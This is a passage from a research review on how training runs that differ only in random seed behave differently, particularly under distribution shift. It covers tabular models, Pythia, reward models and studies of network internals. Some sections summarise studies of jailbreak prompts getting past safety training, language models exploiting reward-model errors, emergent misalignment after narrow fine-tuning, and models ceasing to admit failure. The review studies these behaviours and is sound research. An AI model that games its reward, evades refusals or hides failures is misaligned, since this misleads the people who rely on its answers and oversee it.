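| Plain neural network | 0.4 / 1.4 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.5 / 1.5 |
| FT-Transformer | 0.8 / 2.9 | 0.5 / 0.8 | 0.6 / 1.0 |

Each new seed also restarted a 100-trial search for the best settings, so these are not strictly runs of one training pipeline. This extra source of variation makes the small gaps more convincing. Gardner and colleagues base their conclusion on overlapping 95% intervals, which is a lenient criterion because the intervals for the shifted college data are almost four points wide. But no gap reaches three points, which also supports their conclusion.

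The larger gaps on the college task may arise because some runs were better than others both in distribution and under shift. For three of the five methods, including the FT-Transformer, the seed with the lowest in-distribution accuracy also had the lowest accuracy under shift, consistent with the linear trend. Noise also contributes, because the shifted test set has only 1,352 rows. The blood-pressure test set has 518,622 rows, too many for noise to explain the plain neural network's 1.5-point gap. On food stamps, a model that always predicted "no" would score 78% under shift, against about 82% for the trained models, which leaves little room for differences between runs.

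### Why some models vary more than others

The type of model explains part of the contrast but cannot be the main reason for it. CatBoost's accuracy hardly depended on the seed, perhaps because tree methods choose each split by searching the data directly. However, LightGBM also uses trees, and its accuracy varied about as much as the plain neural network's. Both neural networks varied far less on tables than the speech recogniser did on Common Voice.

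The kind of shift probably matters more. Across the tabular tasks, the loss of accuracy had a correlation of about 0.7 with the change in the share of "yes" answers. A change of this kind separates runs only to a limited extent. Let p be the share of positives in the original data and p′ the share in the new data. If two runs are equally accurate on the original data and each keeps its error rates within the two classes, their accuracies on the new data differ by

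(p′ − p) · (difference in sensitivity − difference in specificity).

Sensitivity is accuracy on the positives and specificity is accuracy on the negatives. In the blood-pressure task, the share of positives rises from 40% to 58% under shift. If one run had 5 points more sensitivity and 3.4 points less specificity than another, the two would have about the same accuracy in-distribution, and the first would be only 1.5 points more accurate under shift. New cameras and recording conditions can also change the error rates, by different amounts in different runs. But the runs did not differ noticeably on the liver scans, even though the scans came from an outside source.

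Images and sound also contain more overlapping cues than most tables, so models can reach the same in-distribution accuracy in more ways. Hospital records also contain many overlapping cues, but the kidney models' overall scores stayed close together. As with ObjectNet, their disagreements on individual cases largely cancelled out.

The number of training examples does not reliably distinguish models whose runs varied widely from those whose runs varied little. The retinal grader, trained on 2,930 photographs, varied widely, but so did BERT, fine-tuned on 393,000 sentence pairs. The college models, trained on 99,000 rows, varied little. A large training set can still lack variety. Camelyon17's training patches come from only 30 slides, and the 132,553 LibriSpeech utterances are all clean recordings of people reading aloud. Of the experiments described here, only the speech experiment changed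 the training data while keeping the model and the tests the same.

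## Large language models and reward models trained more than once

Pretraining a large language model is expensive, so few people do it twice. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model that took about 15,000 GPU-hours each. As of early 2025 those runs were not public, so outsiders could not test them on shifted data. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small models, or from repeating only the later, cheaper stages of training.

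### Fifty pretraining runs

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added 45 runs to Pythia, a family of open language models, bringing the total to ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed determined both the initial weights and the order of the training text.

At each size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds. Individual answers were less so. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

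κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer and c is the share expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On a test with four options, where c is about 25%, that means the same answer on roughly 62% of questions. Small models have to guess on many questions, which probably accounts for some of the disagreement.

Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, both of models with 410 million parameters. Their accuracy dropped suddenly. They were also the only runs whose training loss spiked, so a developer could spot them from the loss curve without testing on shifted data. Statistics of their weights began to depart from the usual pattern long before accuracy fell, but these statistics predicted final accuracy reliably only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to save much computation.

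Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five of the ten runs at each size through training. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). For a given context c, they define the convergence of two runs as

conv(c) = −E[ Σₛ p(s | c) · log( p(s | c) / p′(s | c) ) ],

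where p and p′ are the two runs' probabilities for token s, and E averages over pairs of runs. The value is zero if the runs make identical predictions and more negative the more they differ. It went through four phases.

| Training steps | Similarity between runs | What the models have learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Nearly constant | Almost nothing: all tokens are about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | How common each token is, regardless of context |
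| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | To use context, which each run does differently at first |
| After 2,000 | Rises slowly in larger models | To make better use of earlier text |

The loss fell throughout, so in the third phase the runs predicted better while growing less alike. In the last phase, larger models converged faster, and the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The five runs at 410 million parameters include one of the two outliers, so ordinary runs of that size may agree more closely than the result suggests.

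These measurements use held-out text from the training distribution, so they are not evidence about shift. The runs differed most on rare tokens, where their predictions ended further apart than at the start of training. Their predictions for common words and for function words such as "the" ended close together. The runs should therefore differ more on text full of rare words than on ordinary text.

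### Failed fine-tuning runs

Some instability appears on in-distribution data. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on 13 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language tests. The standard deviation of accuracy, which the paper calls "variance", ranged from 0.07 points on recognising duplicate questions to 18.22 on SuperGLUE's version of RTE, a small inference task.

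The RTE figure probably reflects runs that failed to train. Average accuracy was 69.6%. Two runs at 47.3%, which is about chance, and three at 84.5% would produce this average and standard deviation. On GLUE's version of the same task, the five runs averaged 84.0%. A developer would see chance-level accuracy on the validation data and discard the run, so such failures do not show that equally accurate runs behave differently on other data.

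The paper also argues that accuracy can be stable across runs even when individual answers change. This is true in general, but the figure for its main example, the paraphrase task MRPC, cannot be right. The paper reports that two runs were both correct on 52% of the examples on average. Average accuracy was 90%, so this figure must be at least 80%.

### Reward models

A reward model predicts which of two replies a person would prefer. It gives each reply y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and training fits the scores to human choices through

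Pr(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Developers then use the scores to improve a language model. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training adjusts the language model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the language model being trained, π₀ is the model before this training, and KL measures how far π has moved from π₀.

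Either method creates a distribution shift, because the reward model learned from ordinary replies but now scores replies selected for their high scores, including any it overrates. This shift depends on the reward model's own errors, whereas the shifts in Miller and colleagues' theorem are random. In this respect it resembles the shifts that D'Amour and colleagues designed to target one run of their random network.

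Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained T5, a text-to-text language model, with five seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned every copy with five more seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These models were almost equally accurate on validation data. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets.

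| Parameters | Summaries | Helpful replies | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 (0.3) | 66.7 (0.7) | 86.7 (0.9) |
| 770 million | 69.3 (0.7) | 68.5 (0.4) | 88.3 (1.2) |
| 3 billion | 71.4 (0.8) | 69.2 (0.6) | 91.3 (0.5) |

The scores diverged on the replies that one of the models had picked as best of n. That model gave them the highest scores, but this alone proves little, since choosing the maximum of several noisy scores favours overestimates. Other reward models from the same pretraining run also scored these replies highly, while those from different pretraining runs scored them significantly lower. Models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed therefore share many errors that change with a new pretraining seed. The gap remained at the largest model size. When choosing the best of 16 summaries or helpful replies, two models from different pretraining runs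 disagreed more than half the time.

As reinforcement learning went on, the reward models' rankings of the language model's replies became less correlated. The correlation fell most when λ was small and the language model could move far from its starting point.

Some errors were common to every seed. Language models trained for factual summaries wrote shorter ones with fewer numbers, regardless of which reward model was used, while those trained for summary quality wrote much longer ones. With three of the five reward models for helpful replies, about half the replies became lists, compared with only 8% in the preference data. Agreement between reward models therefore does not prove that a score is right.

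This experiment dates from 2023 and used models of at most 3 billion parameters. A later paper, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), trained ten reward models on the same data and compared their scores on four sets of prompts and replies, covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The variance between the models' scores averaged more than 4 on each set, and a constant offset between models did not explain it. But all ten models started from the same pretrained model, so the experiment cannot show the effect of changing the pretraining seed.

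### Admitting failure after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also leave unrewarded behaviour to chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained language models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines four given numbers arithmetically, using each once, to reach a target. A program checked the answers, and the reward depended only on whether they were correct. Before this training, the smaller models had learned from examples to admit when an attempt failed. Feng and colleagues counted how often the model from each finished run still did so.

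| Model | Runs | Puzzles solved, % | Failures admitted, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 20 | 34.0–49.0 | 25.7–90.3 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 20 | 37.5–49.2 | 7.2–90.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 8 | 30.2–61.9 | 5.6–62.8 |

For the smallest Qwen model, the standard deviation was 4.8 points for puzzles solved and 18.9 for failures admitted. Both averages are near the middle of the scale, so a ceiling effect does not explain the difference. In twenty runs on a different task, finding the shortest path through a network, admission rates covered nearly the whole possible range. The 32-billion-parameter model was not specially trained to admit failure, only instructed to in its prompt. Its results are less clear because its success rate also varied widely.

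This is underspecification without distribution shift. The test puzzles are the same kind as the training puzzles, but the reward covers only one aspect of the output, so a model can stop admitting failure without changing its measured success rate.

Runs can diverge even when they share a seed. Feng and colleagues kept the seed fixed and changed how the software split each batch of examples, which alters only rounding errors. Across six such configurations, the admission rate ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%. All five repeats of the same configuration reproduced its result exactly. In eight other tests, they restarted from a saved state halfway through training and changed only the later random sampling. In the most extreme test, ten continuations ended with admission rates between 11.2% and 88.0%. The median standard deviation across the tests was 10 percentage points, about half that of complete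 retraining, so much of the divergence can arise in the second half of training.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether the spread between runs was specific to admitting failure. They trained models on examples in which some replies contained the phrase "Thanks for the question", but nothing in the prompt indicated which ones would. After reinforcement learning, the phrase's frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly after reinforcement learning. The spread therefore depends on how firmly training ties a behaviour to a cue.

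A penalty for moving away from the starting model, applied only to failed attempts in the correct format, reduced the standard deviation of the admission rate from 18.9 to 8.9 points. The penalty also slowed learning. When runs without it had the same average success rate as the penalized runs, their standard deviation was 13.9 points, so slower learning explains about half the reduction. In 19 pairs of runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty cut the standard deviation from 28 to 9 points, and the success rate rose by 6.9 points instead of falling.

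The instability is not universal. Results varied less across eight runs with PPO, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, and smaller experiments with the Gemma and Phi models did not show a large spread.

### Refusals and the pretraining seed

Feng and colleagues started all their runs of a given model from one pretrained copy, because developers normally release only one. Chang and colleagues also varied the pretraining, using a public collection with three pretraining runs for each of 25 sets of training text. They gave each of these 75 one-billion-parameter models the same safety training twice, with different seeds. They then tested the resulting 150 models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests written to get around a model's refusals, and collected 20 responses to each.

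For every prompt, Chang and colleagues calculated the share of responses in which a model did not refuse, then correlated these shares between models. With only 20 responses per prompt, the shares from even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. They therefore divided each correlation r by √(ρₐρᵦ), where ρₐ and ρᵦ are the two models' reliabilities, which they estimated by comparing one half of each model's responses with the other half.

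| What differs between the two models | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Safety-training seed | 0.984 |
| Pretraining seed (and sometimes safety-training seed) | 0.811 |
| Pretraining text and run | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run thus changed which prompts got through almost as much as new pretraining text did. Reusing the same seed did little to prevent this. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed on their own hardware, the correlations between the three runs averaged 0.844, much closer to the correlation for runs with different seeds than to the correlation for models that shared a pretraining run.

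The overall rate of non-refusal varied less, because many differences on individual prompts cancelled out. A single model's rate typically differed from the average for its training text by 3.4 points. The training text accounted for 49% of the variance in overall rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%, though all three estimates have wide intervals. Comparing two sets of training text using one model trained on each gave the wrong order 23% of the time.

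The pretraining run matters most in Chang and colleagues' study, as it did for the reward models, yet Feng and colleagues found large differences between runs that started from the same pretrained model. One likely reason is that Chang and colleagues' safety training includes direct examples of refusal, while Feng and colleagues' reward does not depend on whether the model admits failure. Chang and colleagues also left out the reinforcement-learning stages. Neither study shows that one stage of training is always the main source of variation.

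In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned OLMo (7 billion parameters) and T5 (11 billion) with three seeds each and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as sensitivity to how a question frames its options. The biases varied slightly more between seeds than did scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They depended more on the pretrained model than on the fine-tuning data. But the result does not isolate the effect of the pretraining seed, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and training text, and the study used only one pretraining run of each.

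### Sampling noise and emergent misalignment

Language models usually choose words at random in proportion to the predicted probabilities, which adds a source of noise that image classifiers lack. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured this noise in lists of problems that a model seems unable to solve after reinforcement learning. The lists from two training runs had an overlap of 0.751 (the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on either). The lists from two tests of the same model, with 32 attempts per problem, had an overlap of only 0.798. Sampling alone therefore reproduced about 81% of the apparent disagreement between runs.

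In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two language models on two harmless datasets with five seeds each, then counted how many of 440 unsafe requests they fulfilled. Among 20 combinations of model, dataset and training length, the widest gap between seeds was 9 points, from 73% to 82%. If responses were independent, noise could give each score a standard deviation of up to 2 points and spread five runs over about 4.6 points. The observed gap is about twice that, but the same caution applies because it was the largest of 20. There is stronger evidence that fine-tuning made the models fulfil more unsafe requests, which happened in every case.

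Small question sets cause a similar problem in research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as giving risky financial advice, gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on such advice under different learning-rate schedules. Misalignment generally grew as training loss fell. They looked for exceptions, in which one run had both a lower loss and a better alignment score than another. The largest gap in alignment score between two such runs was 10 to 19 points out of 100 on sets of 24 questions, and 1.5 to 4.1 points on sets of 200 or 320.

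The small sets were unreliable even though Zhang and colleagues collected 50 or 100 answers to each question, because extra answers to the same question tell us little about how a run would do on new questions. These runs used different schedules, so they are not repeats of one pipeline and don't provide a misalignment rate per seed. Still, the small gaps on the larger sets are a reason to doubt large differences between seeds measured on a couple of dozen questions.

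In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets for eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. Models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. Even if their overall rates are the same, then, two runs with different seeds are equivalent only if their rates also match for each kind.

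## Evidence from inside the networks

Two runs can score differently even if they learned the same rules. One model that grades retinal images may score higher than another only because its probabilities are better calibrated, and a BERT run may fail on HANS because it tends to answer "entailment" regardless of the sentences it is given. Researchers have to examine the runs' weights and internal activity, or alter them and see what changes, to find out how the runs differ.

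### Mixing the weights of two runs

If two runs of one pipeline end with weights θ_A and θ_B, there is a straight line of possible networks between them:

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1.

At α = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two runs' weights. Researchers measure the loss at several points along this line. *BUMP* (2026) defines the loss barrier as the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of the two runs at its ends. If the barrier is close to zero, the runs are linearly mode connected, and researchers say they lie in the same basin of low loss. A high barrier means the straight line leaves one basin and enters another.

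A barrier alone does not prove that two networks compute different things. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x. Swapping the two neurons changes the list of weights but not the output. Yet the two lists average to zero, so the network halfway between them always outputs zero. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that symmetries like this can make equivalent networks look unrelated, and that transformers have other symmetries besides the reordering of neurons. According to Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, a barrier that remains after allowing for such symmetries does imply different mechanisms, meaning that the two networks ignore different changes to the input.

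### Two basins among the BERT runs

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to the 100 BERT runs of McCoy and colleagues. Because these runs started from the same pretrained copy, their neurons should still correspond across runs. The paper checked this with a standard alignment procedure, which reordered none of them.

For each pair of runs, they built mixed networks at steps of 0.1 and measured the loss on 512 ordinary MNLI pairs. The five runs with the highest accuracy on the HANS pairs that break the lexical overlap rule were well connected to one another, and so were the five with the lowest. The MNLI loss rose partway along the line from a high-scoring run to a low-scoring one.

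Juneja and colleagues sorted all 100 runs using the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between two runs. A clustering algorithm given only these gaps, measured on MNLI data, and no HANS results split the runs into two groups. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Test | Larger group (88 runs) | Smaller group (12 runs) |
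|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4 (0.2) | 83.9 (0.2) |
| HANS, lexical overlap, non-entailment | 30.1 (11.0) | 9.6 (3.3) |

Neither group of runs learned the correct rule. Runs in the smaller group treat a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. Runs in the larger group are more sensitive to syntax, but they more often take the shortcut of accepting a hypothesis merely because it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise.

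Based on the figures in the table, the difference between the two groups explains about 30% of the variance in HANS accuracy, and nearly all the rest lies among the 88 runs of the larger group. A run's relative distance from the centres of the two groups predicts its accuracy better than its group does. Even when Juneja and colleagues used only 256 MNLI pairs, the correlation between this distance and HANS accuracy had an absolute value of 0.65. Like the HANS scores, this suggests that the runs differ by degree.

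The groups also differ in-distribution by half a percentage point on MNLI, which is small but 2.5 times the standard deviation within either group. On a second task, recognising duplicate questions, the two basins differed more clearly in their in-distribution scores than on the shifted test, where the averages were only 1.2 points apart. There, the basins may reflect how well a run learned the task as much as which rule it learned.

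A few further results show how far the picture of separate basins holds:

- Curved paths with nearly constant MNLI loss still join the two basins. Networks along such a path do worse on HANS than the high-scoring run at its end, so low loss on MNLI leaves room for many poor solutions that lie close to good ones.
- On the duplicate-question task, runs near the centre of the smaller basin settled deeper into it as training went on, while some near its edge drifted towards the larger one. More training would not have rescued the central ones.
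- When Juneja and colleagues trained the new output layer first and only then the whole network, the barriers shrank and the clear grouping disappeared. The random output layer therefore seems to help determine where a run ends up.
- RoBERTa runs showed barriers of similar size but no clear groups.

*Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) also links connectivity to generalisation, in this case across languages. It compares adapters, which are small sets of added weights, trained in English and in other languages. For inference and question answering, the English adapter worked in the other languages, and a flat path joined it to the adapters trained in those languages. For mathematics, the path had a barrier.

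### Joining the layers of two runs

Connectivity shows that two runs differ but not where in the network the difference lies. Brown and colleagues looked for its location in the same BERT runs by model stitching. They took the first l layers of one network, f, and passed their output to the remaining layers of another, g:

h(x) = g_{>l}(f_{≤l}(x)).

If h, which joins the lower layers of f to the upper layers of g, still performs the task, then the upper layers of g can use the output of the lower layers of f. Many stitching experiments train a small connecting layer between the two halves. Brown and colleagues did not use one, because runs that start from the same pretrained copy should not need it.

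Researchers took the ten runs that scored best and the ten that scored worst on the HANS lexical overlap pairs, and stitched them together in all 190 pairings, joining the early layers of one run to the later layers of another. They then tested the combined networks on MNLI. Accuracy barely fell when the cut was in the first three quarters of the network, whichever runs they combined. With later cuts, accuracy fell significantly when one half came from a good run and the other from a bad one, but hardly at all when both came from the same group. A separate measure, which compares the statistics of two networks' internal activity without joining them, also grouped the good and bad runs into distinct clusters and located the difference in the late layers.

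These results agree with those of Juneja and colleagues in two ways. Runs that share a basin also have interchangeable late layers, and ordinary MNLI data are enough to tell the groups apart. Both studies examined the same 100 networks, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Brown and colleagues chose only the extremes, so their experiment can't show whether the 80 runs in between form groups or a continuum. The early layers may be similar simply because three passes of fine-tuning changed them very little.

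A failed stitch is better evidence than a successful one. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched together image models with very different biases, and even stitched clustered random noise into trained classifiers. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2026) attributes this to the standard method's failure to account for the input changes that each model ignores. The drop in accuracy when stitching good and bad BERT runs is therefore firmer evidence than the successful stitches in their early layers.

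The word-overlap rule and the more syntactic solution may also share parts. *The Heuristic Core* describes an experiment on a single BERT fine-tuned on MNLI. The researchers switched off half of its attention heads, which pass information between words, choosing which to keep so as to preserve the full network's outputs. They repeated this search with 12 random seeds. All 12 reduced networks stayed within about 3% of the full network's MNLI accuracy, but their accuracy on one HANS template, sentences with an "if" clause, ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%.

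The same nine heads appeared in every reduced network, including sparser ones that failed HANS almost completely. If the full network had contained two rival solutions, the reduced networks that passed HANS should have used different heads from those that failed. Four of the nine heads connect words that occur in both sentences. Removing these heads from the full network made it worse on HANS. The syntactic solution therefore seems to build on word matching and correct it, which would explain why good and bad runs can swap their early layers.

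### Unused features in Camelyon17

The tumour-detection networks differ both in their features and in how the last layer uses them. In a study on measuring underspecification, Teney and colleagues took one of the ten DenseNets from the WILDS baseline and froze everything except its final linear classifier. Retraining this classifier in the ordinary way with six seeds gave 68.4% accuracy at the test hospital, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. This small spread is expected, because fitting a linear classifier to fixed features has essentially one solution, which every seed should reach.

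They then trained 12 classifiers at once on the same frozen features and added a penalty for every pair that relied on the same directions. For classifiers with weight vectors w₁ and w₂, the penalty is

cos²(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ · w₂)² / (‖w₁‖² ‖w₂‖²),

which is zero when the vectors are at right angles. In high dimensions, however, two vectors can be at right angles and still give identical answers, if they differ only in directions along which real images never vary. Teney and colleagues therefore first projected the weights onto the main directions of variation in the image features.

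The accuracies of these 12 classifiers varied more than those of the ten full networks trained with different seeds, which ranged from about 60% to 79%. Accuracy at the new hospitals was not correlated with in-distribution accuracy. The best classifier averaged 81.6% at the test hospital, 13 points above ordinary training. The frozen network already contained features that work there, but ordinary training had made poor use of them.

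The spread is wide because the penalty pushes the classifiers apart, so the spread measures what the features allow rather than what a change of seed would produce. Teney and colleagues also used the test labels to identify the best classifier. This shows that a better one exists, but a hospital without labels could not have found it.

The first network was also a favourable case. When a final step combined the best classifiers, the ten networks gained between 0.9 and 15.1 points over ordinary training, with an average of about 7. The best classifier for the weakest network reached only 63.7%, compared with 84.3% for the strongest. Retraining the last layer recovers part of what a run lacks at a new hospital, and the rest depends on features that networks learn with some seeds but not others.

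The same neglect of useful cues is clearer in an artificial task. Each image consisted of four tiles, such as a handwritten digit and a photograph of a vehicle, and any one tile was enough to give the label. Networks trained in the ordinary way learned only the digits. They scored 99.8% when only the digit was informative and about 50%, which is chance, when only the vehicle was. With the penalty and some further fine-tuning, the best of eight networks scored 67.4% on the vehicles, close to the 68.6% achieved by training on vehicles alone.

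### Pretraining 278 transformers

Nobody knows the correct internal solution for the networks in the BERT and Camelyon17 experiments. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, built an artificial world for which they know the solution. It has 5,175 cities with fixed coordinates. The training text states geometric facts about them, such as the distance between city 6400 and city 8995, but never gives a real city's coordinates. To predict this text well, a model has to work out something like a map.

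Researchers pretrained a six-layer transformer 278 times, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each resulting model on a new task. Given four cities, the model had to state the signed angle between the line joining the first two and the line joining the last two. In each fine-tuning example, the cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The shifted test mixed cities from the two regions, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle.

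The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Always giving the most common angle would score 10%. Yang and Park counted a run as generalising only if it scored above 20.5%, just higher than the best score from any model whose pretraining text had kept the two regions apart. Only 62 of the 278 runs passed this threshold, and only three reached 40%. Yet the median run answered 89% of the unmixed questions correctly, and many runs that failed on mixed questions did as well on unmixed ones as runs that succeeded.

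Small differences in pretraining loss do not explain the range. Yang and Park went back to the point where each run's held-out loss first reached 0.960, to within 0.005, and fine-tuned from there. Among the 266 runs in this comparison, scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45, and they had a correlation of 0.84 with the scores from the finished runs. (The loss is not much use for picking good runs either.)

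### Crossing the seeds

To compare the two stages of training, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 seeds each. The best model always scored between 0.34 and 0.45, and the two worst never exceeded 0.10. Only the three models near the threshold varied much across seeds, with one scoring from 0.09 to 0.31.

The pretraining seed explained 90% of the variance in this comparison, but the researchers had chosen the seven models to cover the whole range, which inflates the figure. With 43 randomly chosen models and ten fine-tuning seeds each, the pretraining seed explained 74%. In the BERT experiments, by contrast, the fine-tuning seed alone produced large differences, so how much each stage matters depends on the task.

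The pretraining seed sets both the initial weights and the order of the data. Yang and Park combined the initial weights from each of ten seeds with the data order from each of the others, which gave 90 new pretraining runs. A seed's original score did not predict how well its initial weights did with other data orders (r = −0.12) or how well its data order did with other initial weights (r = 0.02). The best new combination scored 0.36, while the two seeds it came from had originally scored 0.30 and 0.25.

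Yang and Park conclude that a good run depends on the combination. Because they ran each combination only once, they can't distinguish this from the general sensitivity to tiny changes that Jordan found in image classifiers. In either case, there are no good initial weights to keep and reuse.

### Supplying the true map

If the quality of the internal map limits fine-tuning, a perfect map should remove the limit. In both pretraining and fine-tuning, Yang and Park applied a learned linear transformation to each city's true coordinates and added the result to the network's internal activity whenever the city's name appeared. The average score on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90.

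To test whether the extra input helped merely by marking each city as a single object, the researchers shuffled the coordinates, so that every city kept a consistent but wrong position. Models given these coordinates still answered 87% of unmixed questions correctly but scored only 0.17 on mixed ones. The benefit therefore came from the correct geometry.

The experiment shows that a correct map is enough, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary runs because the assisted models used the map they were given instead of building their own. When Yang and Park removed the coordinates at test time, accuracy fell to chance or below. They also ran this test in a separate implementation with different training settings, so its scores are not comparable with those of the 278 runs.

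### Copying a good run's representation or its behaviour

The next experiment worked with what the runs had learned themselves. Yang and Park took one of the three best runs as a teacher and two poor runs as recipients. They continued the recipients' pretraining on ordinary text, with an added penalty on the distance between their internal states and the teacher's at the fifth of the six layers:

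L = ‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖².

They then fine-tuned the recipients on the angle task and kept the penalty. For comparison, they trained the same recipients to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, which copies the teacher's behaviour without constraining the recipients' internal states.

| What the recipient copied | Score, recipient A | Score, recipient B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.096 | 0.075 |
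| The teacher's predictions | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| The teacher's predictions, with five times the weight | 0.110 | 0.104 |
| The teacher's internal states | 0.280 | 0.271 |
| The teacher's internal states, but only before fine-tuning | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Copying the predictions brought the recipients' outputs closer to the teacher's, but their scores on mixed questions did not change. Two models can therefore make nearly the same predictions on the pretraining text and still respond very differently to the same fine-tuning. Pulling a recipient towards its own earlier states did not help either, so the benefit comes from the teacher and not just from limiting how much the network changes.

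The transfer also worked when the training data had prevented a common map from forming. Yang and Park pretrained models on text that never mentioned an American city together with one from elsewhere. None of 30 fine-tuning runs of these models scored above 0.20, and adding mixed statements after pretraining did not help. Copying the states of a teacher that had seen mixed text raised the score to 0.32.

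In the last row of the table, the penalty ended before fine-tuning began, and most of the gain disappeared (recipient A briefly reached 0.20, then fell back). A good representation seems to help only if something keeps fine-tuning from overwriting it.

The ordinary runs give further evidence of the same problem. Those that changed their weights less during fine-tuning tended to generalise better (r = −0.40). Yang and Park therefore repeated all 278 fine-tuning runs with a penalty on changes to the networks' internal states. With the penalty, runs with poor representations could no longer fit even the unmixed questions well, and in-distribution accuracy now ranged from 0.10 to 0.86.

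This second set of scores predicts which runs make good teachers. Across 274 teachers and one recipient, the recipient's score correlated with the teacher's score under the penalty (r = 0.70). In a smaller test with 29 teachers, the benefit had no positive correlation with the teacher's score after ordinary fine-tuning (r = −0.21). The original range of 0.07 to 0.50 therefore reflects at least two factors, the representation a run forms and the damage fine-tuning does to it. The transfer experiments isolate the representation.

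It is also unclear what makes a representation good. Copying the fifth of six layers copies most of the network's computation as well as its map. Simple measures of the map's geometry, including how well a linear formula recovers the true coordinates, had correlations of at most 0.16 with scores after ordinary fine-tuning. A better predictor was how well a linear formula could read the angle itself from the network before fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.32 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.64 with the penalty. The useful difference between runs may therefore lie partly in how they combine positions, as well as in where they place the cities.

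### The same test in Pythia

Yang and Park repeated the transfer in language models. They used the ten public pretraining runs of Pythia at each of two sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters. They fine-tuned the models on invented facts about which city each person lives in and which country each city belongs to. For 240 of the 400 people, the training text also included the answer to the two-step question of which country the person lives in. They then tested the models on this question for the other 160 people.

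Ordinary fine-tuning gave scores from 0.21 to 0.32 for the smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 for the larger ones. The test had one question for each of 160 people, so independent errors could make the scores of ten equally good runs differ by as much as 0.11 or 0.12. Such errors could therefore explain the whole range for the smaller models, but only about half the range for the larger ones.

Transferring internal states had a much clearer effect. The weakest small model's score rose from 0.222 to 0.403 when it copied a strong run's states at layer 10 of 12, compared with 0.256 in the control, where the penalty held it to its own states. Among the larger models, copying at layers 20 and 22 of 24 raised two weak runs from 0.278 and 0.370 to between 0.47 and 0.56. Copying behaviour again did little, even though the recipients ended up predicting the same next token as the teacher 92 to 96%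 of the time. Transfer from early layers did no better than the control. An earlier attempt on the larger models, with middle layers and stronger penalties, had also failed, so the method needs tuning.

One of the two teachers for the larger models had scored only 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning, no better than the weakest recipient, but its states raised that recipient's score to about 0.5. The Pythia results confirm that deep layers contain something useful that next-token predictions do not convey, but they don't establish that this is why some seeds fine-tune better than others.

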